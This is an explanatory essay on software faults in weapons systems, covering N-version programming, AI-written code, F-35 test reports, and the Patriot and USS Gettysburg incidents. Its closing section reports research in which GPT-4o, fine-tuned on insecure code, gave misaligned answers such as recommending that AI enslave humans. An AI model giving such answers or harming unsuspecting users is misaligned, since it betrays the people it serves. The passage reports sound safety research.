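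In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

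Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions and produced 241 results, one of which was the launch decision. It had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A difference in any of the 241 results counted as a failure.

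Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Versions written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, whereas chance would account for only about two of those failures.

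Some students made the same mistakes in reasoning. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as 0. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs.

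### Why separate teams fail together

Independently written versions can still fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000. If their failures were statistically independent, they would fail together on only one input in a million.

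More generally, let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input, and p its average over all inputs. The probability that two versions both fail is

p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Separate teams would fail independently only if every input were equally hard.

Knight and Leveson's counts also show how much a majority vote would have helped. There are 2,925 ways to choose three of the 27 versions. If k versions fail a test, the number of trios in which at least two fail is

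k(k − 1)(27 − k)/2 + k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6.

Adding this up over all the tests and dividing by 2,925 gives about 37 failures per million tests for an average trio, compared with 702 for an average single version. Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, but it would have made them more than 600 times rarer if the versions had failed independently. A designer who multiplied the failure rates together would have badly overestimated the benefit of voting.

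Three versions cost roughly three times as much as one, and the designer could instead spend that money on far more testing or proof of a single version.

### Objections and replies

The programmers were students, and most had less than a year of experience outside their courses. Knight and Leveson replied that the programmers were all graduate students or final-year students with good grades, and would soon be professionals. The most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version that shared several faults with other versions.

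The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines each, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their results apply only to small pieces of a large system. But few projects could afford to write millions of lines three times, so designers would probably write multiple versions of only a few critical functions, likely including the launch decision.

Another objection is that 200 acceptance tests are too few, and that real developers would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that each test represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years. Advocates of the method had also hoped to save on testing. One of them, Algirdas Avižienis, had suggested combining versions that had gone through no verification or validation.

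Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the faults behind the failures and concluded that small changes, such as using different programming languages, would probably not have made the versions much more different. This is plausible for the straight-line mistake, since a student who forgets about 180 degrees would do so in any language.

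Knight and Leveson tested only one application and did not claim that the method never works. They thought that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability. But one careful counterexample is enough to show that nobody can simply assume that versions fail independently. For the most demanding systems, testing cannot show whether they do, because, as Butler and Finelli argued, joint failures would be too rare to measure.

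Two versions can still be valuable when the system can respond safely to a disagreement between them. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red. A missile launcher could similarly block firing. A ship's decoy program has no safe response, because launching no decoy may lose the ship. Comparing versions also does not help when both make the same mistake.

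### More code and less human review

AI has made separate versions much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with them again. But versions written by one AI model come from the same training, and different models may have learned from much of the same text, so their versions could easily share mistakes, as the students' did. Repeating the 1986 experiment with AI models as the programmers could test this.

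*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about what happens when AI writes most of a company's code. It followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the program.

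Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, then subtracted the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and might also have come partly from AI.

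By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored, and the total had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI tools reviewed about 84 percent, up from 19 percent.

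He and colleagues found no visible collapse in quality. Changes that undid earlier ones made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before, and AI-authored changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But if the number of changes triples and the share of bad ones stays constant, the number of bad ones also triples. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than other work. The study could not determine whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and its measures would miss any fault that nobody had noticed yet.

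The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines, which is in the range of a warship's software. People there now know less of the program than before because they didn't write most of the new code or read it closely. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction requires human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, but approval can involve very little review. At the company, humans approved about half of the pull requests without leaving a comment.

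With AI, developers' output rose by 44 percent in parts of the code begun since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older parts, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Weapons programmes with decades-old software may therefore see smaller gains than this company did.

### AI that searches for defects

AI can also find faults that people miss. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built automatic systems to search 54 million lines of widely used open-source code. The organisers had planted flaws in the code so they could measure how many the systems missed. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. AI models have become much better at working with code since then.

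Without planted flaws, it is hard to know how many remain after a search. One method is to run two searches and compare them. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 40 appear in both lists, the estimated total is

60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

The two searches found 70 different flaws between them, so about five should remain if the searches are independent. If both tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. Two AI models with similar training could leave many more than five flaws undetected, even though their results appear to confirm each other.

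He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. The company's 84 percent figure measures how much code the AI tools reviewed, not how many of its defects they found.

### Whether an AI model can know a whole program

A person would need years to read the F-35's on-board code, but many copies of an AI model working in parallel could read it in a day. This weakens the claim that nobody can be familiar with all of a large program. For instance, a model could detect the clash between the helicopter hold and the jam routine, which neither team could see from its own code alone.

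If each copy reads only part of the program and passes a summary to the others, the copies have the same problem as a human team, because a summary, like an interface, can leave out something important. A model that could read the whole program at once would still be subject to the limits set by Rice's theorem, and it could not determine from the code what an enemy will do.

Engineers can measure how well a model predicts a program. They could draw 1,000 situations from the operational profile, use the model to predict what the program will do in each, and then run the program in a laboratory. If every prediction is right, they can be 95 percent confident that the model is wrong in fewer than about three such situations in 1,000. This would make the program more predictable, whether or not the model understands it as a person does. An officer could use the model before an exercise to predict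 what the program would do in an unusual case, and engineers could check the prediction by running that case.

### From civilian and student code to weapons

Knight and Leveson's students misunderstood geometry and rounding, and weapons engineers use the same mathematics, so it is reasonable to expect independently written versions of weapons software to share mistakes too. The number of joint failures may not be exactly ten times what chance would give, because that ratio depends on the problem, the programmers and the tests.

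The Windows studies covered projects similar in scale to weapons development, with thousands of engineers and tens of millions of lines of code. But contractors divide weapons code among companies that may not be allowed to see each other's work, which could make misunderstandings between teams more common. Stricter reviews and slower releases could make such misunderstandings less common, and the civilian data are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

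Faults in weapons software can also be harder to find and correct. Millions of people used Vista, so six months were enough to reveal many of its faults. A missile may spend years in storage and run its combat software for only a few minutes, so a module with no recorded failures may be sound or may hardly ever have run. The software company that He and colleagues studied could undo a bad change soon after noticing it, but a navy may have to wait for its ships to return to port, and a missile's software cannot be corrected in flight.

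## Test reports and accident investigations of weapons in service

Weapons makers don't usually publish the kind of per-module failure counts that researchers had for Windows. People outside a programme learn how its software behaves mainly from test offices' reports and from investigations after something has gone wrong. DOT&E's reports on the F-35 follow one very large program for several years.

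### The F-35's software from 2023 to 2025

Most F-35s fly with a set of electronics called Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2). Newer jets have TR-3, which replaces the main computers, the memory and the cockpit displays. Each set needs its own software, with version numbers that begin with 30 for TR-2 and 40 for TR-3. The Pentagon wants TR-3 because it can support Block 4, a large package of improvements to the jet's sensors, weapons and electronic warfare equipment.

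DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023, which ended on September 30, 2023, reported that testers had completed only 32 of 205 planned development flights since TR-3 first flew in January 2023. The armed services were refusing new jets until the TR-3 electronics worked better. Operational testers had also been flying early builds of 30R08, the last planned software for TR-2 jets, but had not completed any of its operational tests.

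In February 2024 the operational testers, a joint team from the United States, Britain and Australia, halted their tests of 30R08, citing poor stability and two deficiencies in Category I, the most severe class. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024 adds that the team reported four Category I deficiencies between March and May. Many were in functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of too little regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken.

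The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, a month after the halt. The approval did not contradict the halt, because it was based on operational tests of an older configuration, which testers had finished in September 2023. An approval covers the software that testers flew, and programmers had been working on later versions for years.

By then Lockheed Martin was parking finished TR-3 F-35s because nobody would accept them. Programmers stabilised the new electronics by switching off some combat functions that older jets had. In July 2024 the services agreed to take jets with this reduced software, and the first two went to the Air Force for training. The Pentagon withheld $5 million per jet until the new F-35s could fly in combat, according to Losey (2024) in *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*.

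According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, had told investors in April that jets with the reduced software could go into combat if called on, but DOT&E wrote that the limits of their combat capability were "not known". The programme office called a later build "robust" for training, and Rosenberg reported in *Lockheed Martin F-35s delivered with ‘robust' TR-3 training software* that a fully combat-capable version was due in 2025.

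That version did not arrive on time. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, the services had received 158 TR-3 jets by the end of September 2025, about a fifth of the 812 F-35s delivered to them, and none was combat-capable. Testers had completed no dedicated operational testing of TR-3 jets as the factory was delivering them.

The TR-2 software was late too. DOT&E compared its last three versions:

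| Version | Builds planned | Builds needed | Months from first test flight to release | All planned functions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 | No |

During fiscal 2025 the testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in Category I. Again, many concerned functions that had worked before. This kind of failure, in which a change to one part of a large program disturbs another, is to be expected if Parnas's argument is right. The number of extra builds is a rough measure of how poorly the developers could predict the effects of their changes, although optimistic planning and a shortage of test jets probably explain some of the delay.

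Testers noticed that the newest build was more stable, and in September 2025 they finally began dedicated operational testing of 30R08 in a large exercise.

### Which software was unusable

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report called 30R08, the F-35 software for older TR-2 jets, "predominately unusable" for further operational test events. It called 40R02, the latest TR-3 software, "unsuitable for dedicated OT" (operational testing). The first finding has been widely repeated but wrongly applied to TR-3. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026), for example, said that TR-3 was "predominately unusable" for most of the year.

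The two criticisms have different consequences. Squadrons were still flying earlier, released versions of the TR-2 software, so an unusable 30R08 only deprived them of improvements. The TR-3 jets had no earlier combat version to fall back on. DOT&E also pointed out that TR-3 was only supposed to reproduce the TR-2 functions on new computers. A program that works on one set of computers may fail on another because the timing and the connections between parts differ.

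### The programme's answer

The F-35 programme office complained that a new DOT&E report described shortcomings "without adequately addressing the corrective actions" the office had taken, in a response quoted in Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*.

Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the office, was more candid about the cause when he told senators in June 2026 that for years "software complexity outpaced available integration and test capacity" (Masiello, 2026, *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*). He promised to expand that capacity and to release software on fixed dates instead of waiting for each package to be complete. Fixed dates can stop one troublesome function from delaying all the others, but they will reduce the number of faults only if the office also holds back whatever is not ready.

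Masiello and DOT&E also give different accounts of what pilots received. DOT&E reported that no new combat capability reached the field in fiscal 2025. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), Masiello testified that "last year's upgrade" had delivered seven Block 4 capabilities and that six more would follow in the summer. The seven may have arrived between October and December 2025, after fiscal 2025 ended, or the two offices may count deliveries differently.

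On June 11, 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* stated that the TR-3 jets still could not fly in combat. Meanwhile the military was adding more of them. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reported that a Navy depot had just finished converting its first F-35Bs, the version that can land vertically, from TR-2 to TR-3. In October the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more jets, which Congress still had to approve (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*).

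In an article about the fiscal 2025 report, the aviation news site The Aviationist (2026) argues that the F-35 has proved its maturity in real missions, including those over Iran, and that more than 650 US jets do not have the TR-3 problem. Those missions are good evidence that the older configuration can do its job, but they did not test the TR-3 software.

### What the test reports count and leave out

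DOT&E's public reports give counts of builds, flights, months, deficiencies and jets, but not the probability that the software will complete a combat mission. The office puts its findings on effectiveness in classified reports, and it could not judge 30R08 because there had been too little testing.

Even the public counts of deficiencies are easy to misread. Seventeen reports in one year could mean that the software got worse or that testers flew it more, and a year with few reports may be a year with little testing. In fiscal 2025 the team carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests, mainly because it had lost staff. The programme needs about 12 test jets to have eight ready for most missions. In fiscal 2023 its test jets could perform all their assigned missions only 9 percent of the time.

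Instability in the F-35's sensors and other mission systems is a common software failure, but it hardly appears in the statistics. Pilots may have to restart the unstable systems in flight, which DOT&E warned "could have severe consequences during combat". The jet's maintenance system cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots seldom enter them by hand because the process is cumbersome. If the systems need ten restarts in 1,000 flight hours and pilots record only one, the records will show one restart every 1,000 hours instead of one every 100.

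Slow repairs can also make the jet look more reliable. DOT&E calculates reliability as flight hours divided by failures, and F-35s often fly with broken parts awaiting replacement, which cannot fail again until they are replaced. If a part fails once in every 100 flight hours that it is working and mechanics replace it immediately, it will fail about ten times in 1,000 flight hours. If it is broken for half of those hours, it will fail only about five times, and its apparent reliability will double to 200 hours between failures.

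The usual readiness figures depend heavily on definitions. A jet is "mission capable" if it can perform one of its missions and "fully mission capable" if it can perform all of them. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reports that between fiscal 2021 and 2025 the mission capable rate fell from 67 to 44 percent and the fully mission capable rate from 38 to 25 percent. Air Force officials told GAO that new jets with unfinished software contributed to the decline in 2025. Masiello told senators that TR-3 was "not a degrader", because those jets are mission capable. However, a jet can count as mission capable even if it can only be used to train pilots. Shortages of spare parts and corrosion also lower both rates, so neither rate isolates the effect of software.

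Simulation fills some of the gaps in range testing. The F-35's first full operational test ended with 64 trials in a simulator, which reproduced modern enemy defences that no test range had. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reviewed the workarounds for these and judged the testing adequate, but readers of the public report cannot check that judgement.

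### The clock error at Dhahran

Test reports describe software that programmers are still trying to fix, while accident investigations work backwards from a failure in use. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery defending the area never fired at the Scud. In 1992, GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

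The computer counted the tenths of a second since someone had last started it. To convert the count to seconds, it multiplied by 1/10. Binary numbers cannot express 1/10 exactly, just as decimals cannot express 1/3. The computer kept 23 binary places, so it had to store 1/10 as a whole number divided by 2^23, or 8,388,608. The exact numerator would have been 838,860.8, and the computer dropped the 0.8:

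838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046.

Each tenth of a second was therefore about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so its clock was wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

This mattered because of how the radar followed a target. After detecting an object, the computer predicted where it would be a moment later and looked for it only in a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object was not there, the computer treated the first detection as false and dropped it. GAO calculated how far the gate would shift for a Scud:

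| Hours since start-up | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the shift was large enough for the radar to lose the target.

A slow clock alone should not have caused this. The prediction depends on the time between two radar observations, and if both times come from the same faulty conversion, their errors almost cancel. For observations one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

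The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 why the errors did not cancel. When programmers adapted Patriot to shoot at ballistic missiles, they wrote a more accurate time conversion but used it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer could then subtract a time with the old error from a time without it, which left the whole 0.34-second error in the result. By Skeel's account, the error would have been smaller if the programmers had kept the old conversion throughout.

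On February 11, two weeks before the attack, Israeli users told the Army's Patriot office that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. At that rate it would shift by 50 percent in 20 hours. The office's programmers had a correction ready by February 16. On February 21 the office warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not give a number of hours, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud hit.

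Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, with crews who would move often and run the system for a few hours at a time. Tests that followed that plan would have passed. An endurance test ending with a simulated Scud would have caught the fault. Testers could have done this in minutes by starting the counter at 3,600,000, its value after 100 hours. The failure required only a long run and a fast target, which fits the finding by Kuhn and colleagues that most known failures depend on a few conditions. But a tester would have had to think of running time as a condition to test.

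Correct software might not have saved the soldiers, because Patriots that did fire at Scuds often missed. In a second study, GAO found that only about 9 percent of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the Scud's warhead.

### Patriots and friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on March 23, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The second, on April 2, was a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot operators mistook for an Iraqi ballistic missile, and its pilot died. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet, but nobody was hurt.

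The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft was descending towards the battery, and its path fitted the stored criteria for such a missile. These were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those that Iraq might have. The program seems to have met its specification, but the specification did not suit that war, which is a failure of validation rather than verification.

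Other safeguards failed at the same time. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal so that friendly forces can recognise them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Its crew therefore could not easily compare their radar picture with other units', and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

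A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. It also criticised relying heavily on automatic functions and training crews to trust them. Such trust suits a mass missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each target. In 2003, however, almost everything in the sky was friendly, as coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles.

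Testers could usefully have flown friendly aircraft with dead transponders towards a battery that had lost contact with its neighbours. This could have shown in an afternoon that the system's description of a missile was too broad. Showing that the overall risk was acceptable would have been much harder. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500, and testers would have needed around 60,000 flights without a mistaken shot to show that the rate was lower than that. The comparison is rough, because many sorties never came near a Patriot.

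### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. Gettysburg then fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the ships that night.

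In December 2025, the Navy released its investigation into USS Gettysburg's shooting down of a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the 152-page report lists a rapid series of mistakes, along with rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report's technical findings at length.

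Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, was one of two unreliable pieces of equipment that should have marked the jet as friendly. Gettysburg had lost its connection to the network many times in the preceding days and hours. The investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which friendly aircraft report their own positions.

The other was the ship's IFF system, which failed intermittently. Sometimes it displayed old information, did not show replies in the newest coded mode, or did not match replies with the tracks from a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Sailors knew that the system often failed, but those on duty did not know that it was failing then. A blank screen might have warned them, whereas old information that looks current is more dangerous because it gives the crew no reason to check.

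A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed across the fleet and was "not just a cruiser issue," and that the Navy had worked with contractors to correct the software. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's combat system, a sum that covers more than the IFF fault. Neither officer said how much of the trouble on Gettysburg that night came from software and how much from worn or badly adjusted hardware.

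The investigators judged the captain separately, finding that the decision to shoot "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and "neither responsible nor prudent". They accepted that earlier events, some beyond the captain's control, had left the captain with a poor grasp of the situation, but thought the captain could have understood and allowed for the equipment faults and the crew's weak training. Crew members skipped steps that would have prevented the shot, and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

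Poor preparation made these mistakes more likely. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships, but it had sailed with them on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes. Its radar coverage had been reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had radar problems.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge decisions forcefully enough, and a lack of cohesion in the group, but mentions neither Link 16 nor IFF. A researcher who classified accidents from such summaries would record this one as human error. The longer account does not support blaming the software alone either. A working IFF system would probably have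 shown the crew that the jet was friendly, but a more cautious captain would probably have held fire even without one.

A laboratory test of each system alone might well have missed the problem, because the Navy officer described it as one of interoperability, meaning how systems from different makers work together. A suitable test would run a ship, its aircraft and their networks together at sea, interrupt the data link, feed old IFF replies to the display, and check whether the crew noticed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials called all four of the deployment's investigated accidents preventable. Preventing this one could have started with the ship's records, which already showed weeks of IFF and data-link trouble.

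### The South African gun

People often cite a 2007 accident in South Africa as a software failure, on much weaker evidence. On October 12, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun went out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Because a computer can aim this type of gun, some early news reports suggested a software fault. A 2008 report by Lin and colleagues described the accident as a malfunction of a semi-autonomous robotic cannon.

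No public finding has shown that software was the cause. South African officials announced in early 2008 that the military's board of inquiry had attributed the accident to an undetected mechanical failure. The announcement gave outsiders little with which to check that conclusion, but there is no comparable evidence that software was at fault. Computer-controlled guns also have gears, pins and springs that wear and break, so the computer is not automatically the most likely cause of a failure.

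The case is therefore useful mainly as a warning about lists of "robot" accidents. It also shows why designers should not rely on software alone to keep a gun pointing in a safe direction. A strong mechanical stop that limits how far the gun can turn might protect the people beside it from bad commands and some broken parts.

### Why accidents do not give rates

Investigators study weapons that have failed, and usually only when the failure was serious. They can establish how a failure happened, sometimes in great detail, but not how often such failures happen, because they don't examine the occasions when the same weapon worked.

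Suppose a fleet has one shootdown of a friendly jet, by a ship with a faulty IFF system. If the fleet's crews stood 30 watches with that fault, it is 100 times as dangerous as if they stood 3,000. The investigation report could be the same in both cases. In the Gettysburg case, the Navy has said that the fault was widespread and that more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in sustained combat operations. This suggests that ships usually operated with the fault without a shootdown, but nobody has published the number of watches, so the rate can't be calculated.

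Some failures are much more likely than others to attract an investigation. A ship that shoots down its own side's aircraft leaves a wreck, witnesses and a public scandal. If a software fault makes an interceptor miss, the crew may simply record a miss. Such faults could be more common and still appear in fewer investigations. At Dhahran, the 28 deaths led GAO to examine the clock, but the Israeli users had already found the shift in data from a battery that had suffered no such disaster.

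Their discovery suggests that a record of ordinary use would be a better source of failure rates. The F-35 fleet has flown more than 1.2 million hours, and a complete log of in-flight restarts would show how often its mission systems fail and whether new software makes them fail less often. In every annual report from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025, DOT&E recommended recording those restarts automatically.

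## How flawed training data produces bias and unexpected behaviour

When the Patriot's clock drifted, investigators could trace the error to particular lines of code. A learned component can fail even when every line is correct and the training procedure works as the programmers intended, because the fault may lie in its training examples.

### From examples to behaviour

Errors can enter at every step of developing and installing a model that sorts camera images of vehicles into "missile launcher" and "other vehicle". Developers collect images, and labellers mark which ones show launchers. The training procedure then gradually adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. When the loss stops falling, the developers freeze the numbers and install the model.

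Developers can photograph only the vehicles they can reach, often their own side's, on their own ranges, in decent weather. This produces an unrepresentative sample, one whose mix of examples differs from the operational profile. Civilian collections have the same problem. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021) cites a finding that over half the images in ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million, came from the United States and Britain, and less than 3 percent from China and India. Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, acknowledged in 2020 that the data for current AI systems were "not representative of say, global terrain".

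Wrong labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern. If labellers get one image in ten wrong at random, the errors largely cancel out. But if every labeller mistakes a lorry under a tarpaulin for a launcher, the model will learn to do the same. A test won't reveal this if the same people labelled the test images, because the model's wrong answers will match their wrong labels.

The model's behaviour also depends on how heavily the developers penalise each kind of mistake. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher and all mistakes count equally, a model that never reports a launcher is right 99 percent of the time. The developers might instead count a missed launcher as 100 times worse than a false alarm. For an image with probability p of showing a launcher, the expected penalty is then 1 − p for raising an alarm and 100p for not raising one. A well-trained model will raise an alarm whenever

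100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101,

so it will report vehicles that have only about a 1 percent chance of being launchers. Nobody wrote that rule, but somebody chose the penalty that produced it.

Most recognition models still give an answer when they have few relevant training examples. If the training images show only launchers and lorries, the model will put a combine harvester in one of those two categories, possibly with a high score. It was not trained on harvesters, so its answer depends on which features the harvester happens to share with the vehicles in the data.

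### Cues that work only in the data

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label only in the collected data. If developers photographed the launchers inside a walled compound and the lorries on a road, a model can reduce its loss by recognising the wall. (In a popular story, the US Army trained a network to find tanks and it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, but nobody has traced the story to a documented trial.)

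The shortcut causes errors once the launchers leave the compound. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the software is used. Distribution shift can also cause errors without any shortcut, for example when snow hides the lower half of every vehicle or the enemy fields a new type of launcher.

Developers may not know which cue their model uses. If every launcher in the training data has long tubes and eight wheels, one model may rely on the tubes and another on the wheels. Both may score 99 percent in tests, but they will classify an eight-wheeled crane differently. This problem is called underspecification. The data and tests don't determine which of several models the developers will get, and those models behave differently in use.

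### What an accuracy figure can hide

Suppose a recogniser is right 99 percent of the time in desert and 60 percent of the time in towns. On test data that are 95 percent desert, its accuracy is

0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60 ≈ 97 percent.

In a region where 90 percent of scenes are towns, the same software manages only

0.10 × 99 + 0.90 × 60 ≈ 64 percent.

Developers can avoid this problem by reporting desert and town results separately, since a planner can then work out the accuracy for any mix of the two. But they need enough examples of each. A test of 1,000 scenes that are 95 percent desert includes only 50 towns, and 30 correct answers out of 50 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 45 to 74 percent. Estimating town accuracy to within three percentage points would take about 1,000 town scenes, and the estimate would still apply only to towns that resemble the ones in the test.

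A detector can also become much less useful simply because targets are rare. Take one with 95 percent sensitivity, meaning that it reports 95 percent of targets, and 95 percent specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95 percent of everything else. Among 10,000 vehicles of which 100 are targets, it reports 95 targets and 495 other vehicles. The share of its alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 percent.

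| Share of vehicles that are targets | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 68 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 16 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 percent |

Developers who test on equal numbers of targets and other vehicles will see the figure in the first row. Where one vehicle in 100 is a target, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 of the other vehicles to about one in 2,000 for 95 percent of alarms to be right.

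A second detector that checks each alarm could raise the share of alarms that are correct from 16 to 78 percent, if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent. A detector trained on the same images would probably repeat many of the same false alarms, much as Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same errors in their programs.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A vehicle recogniser trained on bad data misjudges vehicles, but flawed training on one task can also change a language model's behaviour on very different tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending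 that AI enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models on secure code, and on the same flawed code with examples in which the user requested it for a computer security class. Neither kind of training had this effect. The flaws in the code therefore cannot explain the change by themselves, and the apparent harm to an unsuspecting user seems to matter. Because the researchers chose the questions, the 20 percent figure is not a rate for ordinary use.

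Underspecification may be part of the explanation. The examples fit both a narrow habit of writing bad code and a general habit of harming the user, and nothing in the data ruled out the general one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes related work in which researchers argue that the broad change is easier to induce than the narrow one, and other work that links the broad change to internal patterns resembling an "evil" character. The explanation is still unsettled, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

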